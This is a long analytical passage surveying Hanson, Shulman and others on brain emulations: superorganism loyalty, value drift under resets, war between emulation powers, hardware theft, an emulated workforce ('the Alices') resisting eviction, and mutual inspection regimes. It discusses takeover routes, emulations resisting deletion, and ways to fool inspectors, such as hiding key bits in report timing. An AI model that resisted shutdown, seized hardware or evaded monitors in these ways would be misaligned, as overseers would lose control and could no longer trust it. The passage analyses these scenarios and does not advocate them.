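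Copies with the same values may still not share an aim. Two copies who each value their own survival above everything else would compete if there were only enough hardware to run one of them. A commenter under Hanson's post argued that the members of a superorganism need to share one particular value, putting the group's needs, as its command hierarchy expresses them, above their own lives. They could differ in everything else, which would let them specialise. This is a better description of what Shulman's argument requires. But such a group would be only as united as its leaders, and its members wouldn't have to be copies.

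Identical twins are the closest thing to copies that psychologists can study. In *Cooperation and competition between twins*, Segal and Hershberger (1999) had 59 pairs of identical twins and 37 pairs of fraternal twins play a prisoner's dilemma, the kind of trap Miller feared armed forces would fall into over emulations. As the researchers had predicted, the identical twins cooperated more often and more steadily than the fraternal twins.

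Experiments in which identical twins play cooperation games tell us very little about emulations. Willingness to cooperate seems to be partly inherited, so identical twins may do well because both are cooperative people, not because they favour each other. They have also known each other all their lives, and the stakes in a game are much lower than in a decision about which copy to delete. Copies would be more alike than twins, sharing every memory up to the moment of copying, but they would also have more to quarrel about. Adult twins usually have separate homes, savings and spouses, while two copies would remember owning the same house and marrying the same person.

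Copies might cooperate without caring about each other, simply because they think alike. Suppose two copies play a game in which each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and its partner gets nothing. A copy that thinks the other will make the same choice with probability q expects 3q points from cooperating and 5 − 4q from defecting, so cooperating looks better when q is above 5/7, or about 71 per cent. Philosophers disagree about this reasoning, since one copy's choice doesn't cause the other's. The same dispute arises over Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about a being that has predicted the player's choice. In a 2020 survey, 39 per cent of philosophers preferred the answer to that problem that fits with rejecting the reasoning, and 31 per cent preferred the answer that fits with accepting it. The reasoning also becomes less useful as the copies'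 experiences diverge, and it hardly applies when one copy is about to be deleted and the other isn't.

### What resetting costs

Hanson also objected that a team running brief copies of a single saved mind would innovate much less. If copies work long enough to adapt to different tasks, their adaptations may be hard to combine in one mind. The copy that is best on average may be much worse at each task than that task's best specialist.

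If a skill takes a month to learn, a copy that the team resets every night never gets past the first day of training. The team could let one copy practise for a month, test it and make it the new saved state, but its values might have changed by then. Running the copy at high speed would shorten the wait, but the copy would still have a month of experience in which its values could change.

Suppose each day of experience moves a mind's values one unit in a random direction. Random steps partly cancel, so after t days the mind is typically about √t units from where it began, and two copies that have drifted separately are about √(2t) units apart. The table shows the results after a year of twelve 30-day months.

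| How the team resets its copies | Learning kept | Distance from original values | Distance between copies in different jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every night, to a fixed state | None | 1 | 1.4 |
| Every night, to one shared state, updated monthly | 12 months, divided among all jobs | 19 | 1.4 |
| Every night, to a separate state for each job, updated monthly | 12 months in each job | 19 | 27 |
| Never | 12 months in each job | 19 | 27 |

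If all the copies are reset to one shared state, they stay similar while their common values drift. They could remain a bloc for decades and end up serving a purpose their founder would have rejected. They would also learn slowly, since a single trainee would need more than eight years to spend a month on each of a hundred jobs. If each job has its own state, the team gains specialists, but after a year they differ as much as if they had never been reset.

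The team could reduce drift at each update by training a hundred candidates, testing them, and keeping the one whose values had moved least. But the table understates the drift if experience pushes every candidate in the same direction, as police work might make any officer more suspicious. Thirty one-unit steps in the same direction add up to 30 units, while thirty in random directions typically add up to about 5.5.

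A fixed state also goes out of date. A copy started ten years after the team saved the state would have to catch up on ten years of events before it could do much, and whoever wrote its briefing would have great influence over what it did. A guard always started from the same saved state would therefore be loyal but easy to deceive.

The drawbacks of resetting are therefore greatest in research and management, where people have to keep learning, and smallest in guard duty, inspection and routine policing. Shulman's political examples are an army, a bureaucracy and a police force that all share one ideology. Hanson's objection about learning is strong against a superorganism trying to win the market for skilled work, but much weaker against a government that wants reliable guards.

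Hanson also doubted that a team could make minds much more loyal without making them worse in some other way, perhaps less mentally agile, because genetic and cultural evolution has long shaped people to fit into strongly loyal teams. He may be right, but evolution could not have shaped people's loyalty to copies of themselves, and a guard could still do the job with somewhat less mental agility.

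### Combining what specialists have learned

Hanson's objection about specialists would be much weaker if a team could merge them. In *Coalescing Minds*, Sotala and Valpola (2012) propose linking brains so that whatever one mind can consciously recall becomes available to the others. Between 200 and 250 million nerve fibres connect the two halves of a human brain, and they think joining two brains would probably take at least millions of connections. Surgeons are far from able to make that many. But if both brains were emulations on the same computer, adding a connection between them might be no different from adding one within either.

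The brains would still have to learn what each other's signals meant. For a living brain joined to an artificial extension of its cortex, Sotala and Valpola expect this to take at least days, and more likely months or years. Two copies of one template might learn faster because they start with the same wiring, but nobody knows whether the merged mind would stay sane.

If merging worked, it could produce a tighter bloc than loyalty does. Members of a large group are tempted to leave the work to others, and allies worry about betrayal. Two fully merged minds have no separate interests, so neither can cheat the other. But they might find out too late that their aims differed, as in Sotala and Valpola's example of two communists who merge and then discover that one wants Leninism and the other Maoism. An enemy could also build a deliberately flawed mind and send it to merge with them.

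Whether merging would solve the problem of resets depends on whether a team can transfer memories and skills without transferring values. Sotala and Valpola leave that question open. If it can, the team could keep one trusted set of values permanently and add each specialist's skills to it. Otherwise, every merger would bring the specialists' value drift back into the common mind. Hanson thought it far from obvious that anyone could separate a large mind's values from its other parts. Brains store what they learn in changes spread across many synapses, not in separate files, which gives his doubt some support.

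### Contracts instead of devotion

In Hanson's view, most of the gains that Shulman describes don't require a superorganism, because property rights, contracts and trade can secure them with little effort. Farmers have long faced starvation if they couldn't get enough food from their land, and more efficient farmers have often driven others out, without sharing a common purpose. An emulation could agree before copying that each copy would start life with certain resources and end when it could no longer pay for its hardware. Teams would have to select for people who accept such terms peacefully, but Hanson thought this would take much less selection than finding people devoted to a superorganism. Copies would need property rights anyway to protect themselves from theft and enslavement by other lineages, so applying the same rules within a lineage would take little extra effort.

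In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects most emulations to be temporary copies that end after a short task. He and Shulman agree that short-lived copies would do much of the work, but disagree about whether those copies need a common cause. Hanson is probably right that they don't need one for ordinary work. A programmer can agree in the morning that her afternoon copy will end at five o'clock. If the copy keeps to the agreement, or the owner of the hardware enforces it, the team gets as much work from each machine as a superorganism would.

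Contracts are much less useful where no court can enforce them. A firm can't usually sue a foreign government that has stolen its workers, and conspirators can't take one another to court. A contract with the police is worth little if the police are also the ones enforcing it. Shulman's paper includes political action among the activities for which legal methods of coordination may be unavailable. Shared aims would matter most in these situations, which are also the ones where one party might come to rule the rest.

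Hanson later added a concession to his post. He expected training to have a naturally efficient scale, with copies of one intensely trained mind doing all the work in some range of tasks. He thought these copies would coordinate "a bit better" because they could agree on values more easily, but he saw no particular reason for this to lead to much more coordination on larger scales.

### How large a bloc could be

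The case for copying workers at their peak supports only a small bloc. Copies that start from the same saved moment share a task and a recent past, and they end within hours, so they would make an unusually close work group. Hanson's concession extends some of this closeness to everyone who does the same kind of job, which could mean 100,000 copies in a large profession. But copies who worked for competing employers, like those of Ines the auditor, would have conflicting interests as well as a shared background.

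Shared experiments and control over copying support a bloc the size of a firm, or a lineage organised like one. Such a bloc needs somebody to keep the archive of saved minds, choose the experiments and decide how to use the profits. As a lineage enters more occupations, its members' values drift further apart. A lineage of a billion people spread over every industry would probably be about as united as a nation, unless merging turned out to work well.

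Loyalty tests and resets could also hold together groups as large as a state's armed forces and police. Once a government has tested one saved mind, it can run as many copies as its hardware allows. Shulman suggests that a copy might watch each of the other residents for forbidden weapons or illegal copying. At $1 an hour, watching one person around the clock costs $8,760 a year, so a country of ten million people would pay about $88 billion a year. At $100 an hour, the bill would be $8.8 trillion, which no country of that size could afford.

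This is the strongest part of Shulman's case, and Hanson hardly addresses it in his reply. Even so, the watchers would be a tool of the state rather than an independent power. The people who governed couldn't reset themselves every night, because they would need to remember their decisions. They would keep learning, changing their minds and quarrelling, and the watchers would serve whichever faction controlled the archive and the briefings.

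None of these arguments shows that one lineage's values would spread across the world. Hanson criticised Shulman for inferring a world-sized group from somewhat larger ones, but Shulman's route to a singleton doesn't require everyone to share the same values. He imagines several superorganisms that keep their different aims and enforce treaties through joint teams of inspectors. Sotala and Valpola describe a closer union, in which minds with different aims merge into one that pursues both. For example, a mind that wants to protect Finland's economic interests could merge with one that wants to protect Sweden's. A world-sized bloc would need an agreement of this kind or a conquest, and conquest might be more tempting for superorganisms because their members could accept enormous casualties.

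## Would rival teams stay at peace, and would emulations obey their owners?

Even a superorganism that could accept enormous casualties would need a reason to go to war. In the comments on Hanson's *Emulations Go Foom* and in several posts over the following week, Shulman and Hanson argued about whether emulation would create one.

### Reasons to disarm a rival

Shulman doubted that trade would restrain rulers once human labour was worth less than people's upkeep. By the same reasoning, he expected states with no material interest in peace to be less peaceful, and he expected any state that could safely disarm all the others to do so. He also thought governments would give unclaimed resources to their own citizens or leaders, since they spend so little on foreigners and future generations.

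His point about trade concerns human outsiders, but emulation would also weaken trade between teams. A team that can copy its own best engineer has little need to hire another team's. It would still want minerals, electricity, chips and sometimes a better template, but a conqueror could seize all of these. A conqueror that captured a data centre intact could run its own copies there the same day, without having to persuade captured human engineers to work.

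Miller went further and argued that war is rare today mostly because it doesn't benefit those who start it. If ten people share an island with limited food, any one of them might live longest by killing the other nine, and he thought ten billion people in a universe with limited energy might be in the same position. The island example leaves out the risk to the killer and anything the other nine could produce. Shulman still expected the strongest power to disarm the others instead of killing them, even if attack became much easier than defence.

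Hanson replied that emulation was a way of cutting costs, and was no more likely than most such technologies to produce a single winner. He said it was nothing like nuclear weapons, which are only good for war. He asked Shulman to imagine what people who thought war was unlikely would choose. Miller answered that this reminded him of Neville Chamberlain.

A week later, in *Total Tech Wars*, Hanson argued that expecting war could cause it. Every new technology leaves some people better off than others, so anyone can describe it as a race. Anyone can also describe a conflict as a total war, in which the enemy will accept nothing short of complete victory and cooperation is a mistake. He wrote that a total war exists whenever any substantial group believes it does. It needn't involve shooting at first, because a side may do best by growing quietly and turning its resources into weapons at the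 end.

He did accept that emulation was the largest technological disruption he could foresee. With a hardware overhang, the first group to succeed could become enormously rich, and if it believed it was in a total war, it might use its wealth to seek overwhelming military superiority. But he saw nothing in the technology that required this. Governments have wasted a lot of money on races they thought their regions had to win, and he thought they overestimated both the advantage of being first and the harm of being second.

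Hanson's 2008 remark that war is "rare and increasingly so" shouldn't carry much weight here. *Big war remains possible* (Hanson 2019) reports a poll in which most of his Twitter followers predicted that no 15-year period in the next 80 years would have a war death rate above the median of the past four centuries. As its title suggests, he was less confident.

Yudkowsky's answer to *Total Tech Wars* distinguishes three cases. If progress is smooth enough, he said, nobody can dominate even if the participants share nothing. If it is somewhat steeper, one participant will pull ahead unless they share. If it is steeper still, a single discovery may let its owner take over whatever the others have shared. A prediction of war can be self-fulfilling only in the middle case. Emulation could fall into any of the three, depending on whether a team's capability doubles every 18 months, every few months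 or every few days.

The world could also move from one outcome to another. In a comment on *Singletons Rule OK*, Yudkowsky's next post, Miller suggested that Hanson was describing the years after the first emulations, and Yudkowsky the moment when progress becomes explosive. If a long gap separates the two periods, both men could be right, and a peaceful first decade of emulation would be weak evidence about the explosive period.

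### When a rival that is falling behind would strike

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), by the political scientist James Fearon, offers a more exact test of whether rival teams would stay at peace, using a theory of war that doesn't assume hatred or miscalculation. War destroys things, so there is usually some settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. But if one side is growing stronger, it can't credibly promise to honour today's settlement once it has the power to demand a better one. The declining side may then attack to avoid having to accept a worse settlement later, even if it doesn't expect to be attacked.

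A simplified version of the argument can be written as an inequality. Let p be the declining rival's chance of winning a war now, and q its chance after the leader has pulled ahead. Let c be the cost of the war to the rival, as a fraction of everything at stake, and w the fraction of the total value that anyone can enjoy before the balance shifts. A war now is worth p − c to the rival. If it waits, the most the leader can offer is everything until the shift, which is worth w. After that the rival can expect a share q of the remainder. It therefore does better to attack when

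p − q > c + w(1 − q).

If the world's long-term future is at stake, one year is a tiny fraction of it, so w is close to zero. The rival then attacks if its chance of winning is about to fall by more than the losses from war.

Suppose the leader and the rival are equally strong when the leader's first emulations start working, and each side's chance of winning equals its share of their combined strength. Suppose also that the leader then grows for a year while the rival does not.

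| Leader's doubling time | Leader's strength after a year, relative to the rival | Rival's chance of winning by then | Rival attacks now if war costs it less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 1.6 times | 39% | 11% of the stake |
| 12 months | 2 times | 33% | 17% |
| 4 months | 8 times | 11% | 39% |
| 1 month | 4,096 times | Almost none | 50% |

Hanson's comparison with other cost-cutting technologies fits the first row well. States have often accepted shifts of that size, as Britain did when the United States overtook it. In the bottom rows, emulation would be dangerous even if nobody had built it for war, because a rival can't separate the leader's economic growth from its military potential. If both sides have nuclear weapons and the rival's losses in a war would exceed half the value of what is at stake, the rival doesn't attack even with monthly doubling. But a fast-growing leader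 might find a way to neutralise those weapons, and a rival that had waited would then lose its protection.

A rival can act only on a shift it can see, so a leader who kept its emulations secret, as Shulman thought possible, would be safe from this kind of attack for a while. But that secrecy would also make every state suspicious of the others' server farms. Hanson also noted that a big technological change makes the result of a contest less predictable, which gives hope to the weaker side and worries the stronger one. A weak state might therefore welcome the race, while the established power might consider using force.

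Two equal teams could also fight because striking first gives an advantage. According to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Peter Eckersley, May 27, 2015* (2015), the computer scientist Peter Eckersley warned that rival groups of emulations might have reasons to attack before being attacked, and that the fighting might escalate in unexpected ways. Suppose a team wins 70 per cent of the time if it strikes first and 30 per cent if its rival does. In Fearon's framework, no division of the spoils can then satisfy both sides if their combined losses from war are less than 40 per cent of the stake. The advantage of striking first may be particularly large in attacks on software, since the attacker can choose a flaw that the defender doesn't know about.

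### Deterring a team that accepts death

Nuclear deterrence assumes that the people on each side don't want to die. Shulman asks what would happen if one side didn't mind. In his example, two powers have weapons of mass destruction. A surprise attack by either would completely destroy the other, but the victim's retaliation would kill 90 per cent of the attacker's inhabitants. Ordinary people, or emulations who want to survive, would each face a 90 per cent chance of death. Shulman argues that these losses would be no worse for a superorganism than everyday deletion, because it could replace its lost members as it built new hardware.

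If the survivors can double their hardware every month, they return to their old size in about 3.3 months, since 2 to the power of 3.3 is about 10. If doubling takes a year, they need 3.3 years, and if it takes 18 months, they need about five years. The estimate also assumes the retaliation leaves the survivors able to build at their usual rate. Recovery would take much longer if nuclear weapons destroyed the chip factories and power stations.

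The example has only two powers. If a third of the same size stays out of the war, the attacker ends up a tenth as large as the bystander, and stays that way if both grow at the same rate. A superorganism that cared about its aims would see that by attacking it would lose nine-tenths of its strength and help another power win. This is a good reason to think that several powers would be safer than two, at least until they formed alliances.

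Shulman doesn't draw this conclusion, but the example implies that an effective threat against such a power would have to target its hardware and stored minds. Someone who cares only about her own survival faces the same risk from a retaliation that is certain to kill 90 per cent of the members as from one that has a 90 per cent chance of destroying everything, including the archive. A superorganism has more to fear from the second, which would probably end everything it wants, whereas the first would only delay it.

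The archive would be hard to destroy. Schons estimates that a saved mind would take up one to three million gigabytes, which would fit on 50 to 150 large hard drives, so a team could hide copies in several countries. The machines that run emulations would be much easier to find. If each emulation needs at least 12,500 data-centre chips, any sizeable workforce would need enormous buildings with their own electricity supply. Teams would therefore deter each other mostly by threatening data centres, power stations and chip factories, because losing these would set a team back relative to its rivals.

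The rulers might also be easier to deter than their soldiers. Rulers who were ordinary people and used a superorganism as their army would still fear for their own lives, though they would no longer have to worry about the grief and anger of soldiers' families. Shulman's example fully applies only if the rulers are as willing to be replaced as their soldiers.

### Stolen workers and stolen machines

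A team could also gain on its rivals without destroying anything, by breaking into their computers. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) argue in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* that the safety of emulation depends heavily on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security. Emulation looks comparatively safe if owners can enforce their rights to processor time, but its arrival is more likely to destabilise relations between states if processor time is easy to steal.

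An intruder could copy a mind out of a rival's machines or run its own minds on them. The two kinds of theft would affect the balance between teams differently. A thief who copies the world's best engineer gets a workforce without paying for the scan or the training, but the victim still has the engineer. If weak teams steal from strong ones, copying spreads the technology and narrows the gaps. Copying a mind of one to three million gigabytes over a line that carries 100 gigabits a second would take one to three days, so a careful owner might notice and cut the connection.

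Stealing a copy of an emulated guard would be more damaging than stealing a copy of an engineer, because a lie or bribe that worked on the stolen guard might work on all the other copies still on duty.

A team that steals processor time from its rivals might use it to steal more. Suppose an intruder controls 1 per cent of the world's machines and uses them to run emulated hackers. Each week the hackers seize half a machine for every machine they run on, while the owners recover 30 per cent of the machines they have lost. The intruder's holdings then grow by 20 per cent a week and, if that rate holds, pass half of all machines in about five months. If the owners recover 60 per cent a week, the holdings shrink by 10 per cent a week and the attack dies out. Many teams can coexist at the higher recovery rate, but at the lower one whoever starts stealing first may end up with everyone's hardware.

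Emulations would work for both attackers and defenders. Suppose the software protecting a data centre has hidden flaws, and whoever finds a flaw first either repairs it or exploits it. The owner stays secure only if defenders find every flaw first. The table compares two cases. In the first, an owner defends its own secret software against an equally large attacker. In the second, ten such teams share their software and repair it together.

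| Hidden flaws | Chance that one team alone stays secure | Chance that ten teams together stay secure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 91% |
| 5 | 3% | 62% |
| 20 | About one in a million | 15% |
| 100 | Practically none | Less than 0.01% |

The model ignores how published code helps attackers, so it overstates the benefits of openness. Even so, sharing in the model does a lot of good when there are few flaws and almost none when there are many. Eckersley and Sandberg also conclude that the value of openness depends on security. They think open development would make emulation safer if the computers that run emulations can be kept secure, and they cite some arguments that this may be possible. They tentatively recommend open scientific methods and free, open-source software. But if computer insecurity is "deep and unavoidable", openness may be more dangerous than secrecy.

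Openness also eases Fearon's problem, because a leader that publishes its methods pulls ahead more slowly and its rivals have less reason to attack early. But publishing doesn't equalise hardware, and Yudkowsky pointed out that each participant would have to trust all the others not to hold back some trick for running emulations ten times as fast. When computers are easy to break into, publishing also means that anyone who steals an emulation already knows how to run it.

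An emulation is particularly hard to protect while it is running. In the 2015 conversation with Open Philanthropy, Eckersley said that engineers could build computers that keep data encrypted at all times, but that nobody did because such machines are inconvenient to work with. Cloud companies commonly encrypted data in transit and decrypted it on their servers for processing. Chip makers have since started selling processors, such as Nvidia's H100, that can shield data from the machine's owner during processing, but researchers have broken several designs of this kind. A team that rents its hardware therefore has to put a lot of trust in the hardware's owner.

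Eckersley and Sandberg also think emulation would be safer if it came sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. They are less sure, but think it might also be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, since there would be more emulations at the start. These two goals can conflict, because a long wait between the scans and a working model of neurons would create a hardware overhang.

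### The Alices and the Bobs

A team that keeps out thieves and deters its rivals may still lose control of its own workers. In *“Evicting” brain emulations*, Shulman imagines millions of emulated programmers living on one of Google's server farms. All are copies of a template called Alice and specialise in one programming language. A new language replaces it, and copies of another template, Bob, offer the same service more cheaply. The Alices know that Google will soon evict them, which for emulations without savings means death. Shulman asks whether they would comply, or use politics, violence and anything else they could think of to get enough capital to go on living.

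The Alices might find many allies, because with subsistence wages and constant retraining, most other emulations would also expect a new template to replace them before long. The owners might have only legal title, and Shulman argues that numbers, abilities and access to weapons often matter more than title, particularly if emulations also make up the armed forces. He concludes that workers would probably expropriate the owners unless the owners could reliably ensure "self-sacrificing obedience", by force or by shaping what the emulations wanted.

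Unlike ordinary landlords, owners can pause a tenant by cutting the power. But a revolt that begins in software may be over before a human owner notices it. At a thousand times human speed, the Alices could hold six weeks of meetings in an hour. At five times human speed, near the limit that the LessWrong estimate of running costs gives for current hardware, they could hold only five hours of meetings in that time. The faster the workers are, the more their owners have to rely on equally fast guards, who would be emulations and might themselves be facing replacement.

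The damage a revolt could do also depends on where the Alices work. Programmers who maintain the server farm's own security could lock their owners out, but even a million Alices who write accounting software on isolated machines would have very little leverage.

### How owners might avoid a revolt

Hanson replied the next day in *When Life Is Cheap, Death Is Cheap*. He pointed out that people with ordinary personalities, in poor societies, have put up with mass slavery, starvation, the killing of the elderly and enormous inequalities that differences in ability couldn't justify. The rich survived in these societies, very few of which were totalitarian. He thought our attitude to death was a luxury that poor cultures couldn't sustain.

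He is right that the poor have rarely exterminated the rich, but history is less reliable evidence about emulations. Peasants were usually scattered, badly informed and less educated than their rulers. The Alices would be among the most capable people who ever lived, could talk to one another instantly, and would all get the same bad news on the same day.

Hanson suggests practical ways to take away some of these advantages. Owners could fit hardware with devices that track and disable it when a loan goes unpaid. They could bring in better versions slowly, so that displaced workers have no obvious moment to rebel, and avoid housing copies close together if they will become obsolete at the same time. They could hire lineages trained in several skills, so that no lineage disappears when one skill is no longer needed. They could check how a mind behaved in simulated revolts before hiring it.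 The owners who cut off the power could also be other copies of the mind being shut down.

Some of these measures have drawbacks that Hanson doesn't discuss. Replacing the Alices a few at a time stops them from all rebelling on the same day, but it also gives those who remain more time to prepare. An Alice who owns the machine might end another Alice's life more gently than anyone else would, but she might also be the first to side with her. A copy who is about to end will take comfort in her lineage being trained in several skills only if she cares more about the lineage's survival than her own.

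The terms an emulation accepts before it is copied could include a pension. Hanson suggested that owners might have to guarantee each worker a minimum retirement, perhaps endless life at low speed in a cheap virtual world. If an emulation costs $1 an hour to run at human speed, or $8,760 a year, it costs $8.76 a year at a thousandth of that speed. With an interest rate of 5 per cent and constant hardware prices, a fund of $175 would pay for the slower life indefinitely. For an emulation that works for several years, this is a small price for avoiding a revolt, as it equals 2 per cent of one year's running costs at human speed. For a copy that works for only an hour, the fund would cost 175 times as much as running the copy, so no competitive employer would offer it.

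Even the 2 per cent might be too much, since a gap of that size can exclude a template from the market. Hanson himself expected cultures that had few revolts without such guarantees to have a substantial competitive advantage. Caplan expected employers to choose docile minds. He noted on Econlib that slave owners used to send rebellious slaves to "breakers", and he thought emulation would achieve the same result faster.

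Hanson defended the bargain by saying that if possible people could take part in it, they would prefer a chance at a short life to no life at all. Shulman objected that people who don't yet exist can't take part in any deal. A template who agrees on behalf of her copies is making a promise that they will have to keep. Unlike a human child, who never agreed to the terms of its birth, a copy will remember having agreed, but that memory may not count for much when the copy is about to be shut down.

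Shulman accepted that methods like Hanson's could work, but argued that they could lead to a singleton. If owners can make whole lineages submit to deletion, he said, a state could use the same methods to build an obedient population and take over the world with it. Hanson answered that repossessing hardware and checking job applicants for a peaceful history, which people already do, are nowhere near enough to produce a world dictatorship.

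Hanson is right that evicting the Alices takes less control than conquering the world. An owner can evict them if they are unable or unwilling to resist together, while a state bent on conquest needs emulations who will fight, improvise and stay loyal when nobody is watching. But every owner in Hanson's scenario depends on a police force that would put down a revolt. If the police are emulations, somebody must have solved the harder problem of making them loyal, and whoever controls them has a large part of what Shulman's state would need.

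### What would happen to biological humans?

People who never become emulations could be in the Alices' position or the owners', depending on what they own. Caplan complained on Econlib that *The Age of Em* contains very little about their lives. Hanson had discussed them more fully in a 2006 email exchange with the bioethicist James Hughes, published as Hanson and Hughes (2007), *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"*.

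Both men expected most people to lose their jobs. Hanson saw "pretty much no way" to avoid this once emulations were cheap, because most people's labour would be worth too little to live on. But he expected total wealth to rise, so anyone who owned shares or land could be better off. He worried about people who hadn't insured themselves this way, and suggested taxing emulations and their copies to compensate those who lost out. Hughes, who owned shares in mutual funds, was not reassured. He expected unaccountable elites to keep controlling political institutions while inequality grew, and wanted a guaranteed basic income and strong regulation to slow the change.

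They also found it surprisingly hard to say who would be poor. Suppose a human has an income of $500 a year and needs $1,000 to survive, while each of a billion copies in one lineage earns $1 a year and needs $1. The human is 500 times as rich as any copy, but the lineage as a whole is two million times as rich as the human. Only the copies earn enough to survive. When Hughes said he wanted to redistribute from rich to poor regardless of number or kind, Hanson kept asking which of these he meant.

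Hughes eventually conceded that copying raised a serious problem for democracy. He suggested a legislature with two chambers, one representing personalities and the other bodies. He also proposed a law requiring emulations to keep at least 30 per cent of their processing time for themselves. An employer under that law would need 43 per cent more hardware for the same work, so a country could keep the law only if its rivals had similar ones or couldn't take its business.

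Hanson thought that people would have a weaker claim to help if they refused to become emulations, who are much cheaper to support. Hughes partly agreed, and compared them to people who turn down a future cure for a disability. This argument assumes that ordinary people could afford to convert, but hardly anyone could as long as a scan costs billions. Shulman added that even if conversion were free, almost nobody would have the skills to compete with the best templates.

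Redistribution could also hurt the people whom Hughes wanted to protect, even if nobody hated them. Shulman argued in 2008 that if emulations divided income equally, as modern societies partly do, humans would fall below subsistence. Suppose eight billion humans own the hardware that a trillion emulations run on, and it earns them $10 trillion a year. That is $1,250 for each person, slightly more than the World Bank's extreme poverty line of $3 a day. If the same income were divided equally among all the humans and emulations, each would get about $10 a year. An emulation might need only $1 a year to live, but $10 would feed a human for only a few days.

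Some emulations might also hate their biological owners. Shulman claimed that most genocides of the previous hundred years involved the murder and expropriation of an unusually prosperous minority, and biological owners would be a far smaller and richer minority than any of those. His claim may overstate how often envy was the main cause. His argument about equal shares is stronger because it requires only that voters prefer a fair division to an unfair one.

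Competition among teams would give people cheap goods, and it would give those with money some choice about whom to trust with it. It would also give foreign investors some protection, because a state that seized their data centres would find it harder to attract investment afterwards. That would matter to a state whose economy doubles every 18 months, since it could use outside capital for many years. But if its hardware doubles every month, it could soon build anything investors could offer, and the hardware they have already paid for would be in its territory, where the state could seize it.

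People without capital would have even less to bargain with. A team that supported them out of kindness would have higher costs than one that didn't, and could keep doing it only if it had profit to spare or a government made its competitors pay too. If a team mistreated its workers or neighbours, its rivals might take in refugees but would have little commercial reason to pay for their upkeep.

War between teams would also endanger people who had no part in it. If teams deter each other by threatening data centres and power stations, they threaten infrastructure that nearby towns need for light, heat and clean water. A team that could restore its workforce from an archive in another country might accept the loss of such a site, even though the people living beside it could not be restored.

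## Could rivals keep one another in check for good?

A balance between emulation powers could fail in any year. A 0.1 per cent yearly chance of collapse into rule by one power adds up to a 63 per cent chance within a thousand years. A change from rule by one power to a balance would be rarer, because a singleton, as Bostrom defines it, can prevent any threat to its supremacy. A balance is therefore permanent only if the yearly risk keeps falling, or if something makes rule by one power impossible.

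### What a lasting balance needs

For rivals to keep one another in check for good, leads have to shrink. This happens when each improvement is harder to find than the last, when rivals can copy it, and when no power has far more hardware than the others. Attacking also has to be likely to leave a power worse off than holding back, even if that power is falling behind. Both requirements are easier to meet if capability doubles every year or two than if it doubles every month.

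*Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, a forum post about nations with advanced AI, argues that relative power can't keep shifting dramatically for long, because it is implausible that several groups would each hold a decisive strategic advantage in turn without using it to entrench themselves. The same argument applies to emulation powers that keep overtaking one another. Human leaders might well hold back, but if ten powers hold such an advantage in turn, and each has a one in five chance of using it, the chance that at least one does is 89 per cent.

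New powers must also be able to enter, because old ones will sometimes collapse or merge. The table starts with ten powers, each with a 1 per cent chance per year of losing its independence to another.

| How often a new power appears | Average time until only one is left |
|---|---|
| Never | About 190 years |
| Every 20 years | About 1,100 years |
| Every 10 years | About 29,000 years |

Entry matters much more than the number of powers at the start. A thousand powers with no newcomers would last only about 650 years. The model is too optimistic in one respect, since a power that has absorbed three neighbours is more likely to absorb a fourth. Entry would be hardest while a scan costs billions. Even with a cheap or stolen scan, newcomers would need chips, electricity and land, which established powers could refuse to sell them.

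Finally, the balance lasts only if no coalition absorbs the rest. Suppose three powers hold 40, 35 and 25 per cent of the world's hardware. Any two can defeat the third, but if the two largest divide the smallest equally, they will hold 52.5 and 47.5 per cent, and the weaker one will face a stronger rival alone. The second power would do better to protect the smallest, unless it could get at least 15 of the smallest power's 25 points or the largest power could make a binding promise not to attack it later. Governments usually can't make such promises. Emulations might change this, and the methods that would let all the powers trust a treaty would also help two of them conspire against the third.

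### How rivals could inspect each other

In his 2010 paper, Shulman imagines two states that distrust each other, each governed by copies from its own superorganism. Both want to restrict dangerous technology, but neither will sign a treaty unless it can verify that the other is complying. He proposes that teams with copies from both superorganisms monitor both countries, observing and testing every citizen.

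With joint teams, neither state has to take the other's word for what happens on its territory. A host that wants to hide something has to deceive or win over its rival's copies. But all the teams would be copies of the same two saved minds, so a trick that fools one team may fool them all. With three members, two could also have their copies overlook each other's violations and report only the third's.

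Watching everyone all the time would take two-thirds of all the hardware if the citizens are emulations and each is watched by a two-member team running at the same speed. Random checks would take much less. If a team checks each machine during a random 1 per cent of its working hours, inspection needs only about 2 per cent as much hardware as the citizens do. A forbidden project that takes 500 hours on one machine would then have a 0.7 per cent chance of escaping every check.

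The teams would run inside an open-source program that protects them from tampering, and all members could inspect the sensory data the teams receive. Without these safeguards, the host could edit the inspectors' minds or show them pictures of an empty building. But reading a program doesn't show whether a machine runs it faithfully. In 1984 the computer scientist Ken Thompson showed that a compiler, the tool that turns source code into machine instructions, can insert a back door that appears nowhere in the source. A chip maker could also hide one in the hardware. So the members need hardware they all trust before the scheme can start. As a partial solution, each member could build its own machine, and the members could run the same inspectors on every machine with the same inputs and compare the results. This would expose a machine that alters its inspectors, but not one that secretly copies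 what they know.

Inspectors would learn a lot about the defences of the country they inspected, so Shulman proposes making their messages public and too short to hide a code. This would certainly stop them from sending home a stolen mind, but an encryption key may have only 256 bits. If inspectors could choose the minute of the day when they reported, each report could carry about ten hidden bits, and 26 reports would be enough to send the whole key. The rules would therefore have to fix the timing of reports as well as their length.

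Regularly returning the teams to saved states would erase the secrets they had learned and keep their loyalties from drifting, but it would also help a host that cheats patiently. An inspector who remembers nothing before this morning can't notice that a laboratory has doubled in size since the spring, while the host remembers everything it has tried. If the host tries a new deception every day, and each has a 1 per cent chance of working and looks like an accident if it fails, the chance that at least one works within a year is 97 per cent. A written log would make cheating harder, but a log detailed enough to show slow changes would contain many of the secrets that the resets were meant to erase.

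Each inspector would also have an independent way to alert the outside world, so a violator would have to silence the whole team. Silence would have to count as an alarm too, or the host could cut the power. False alarms are the main difficulty. If there are a million teams of three inspectors, and each inspector raises one false alarm every 10,000 days, there will be 300 false alarms a day, and people will soon ignore them. A state could also send inspectors who were prepared to lie. Shulman's rules allow members to use what the inspectors know when punishing a violation, so a false accusation could be a pretext for a well-informed attack.

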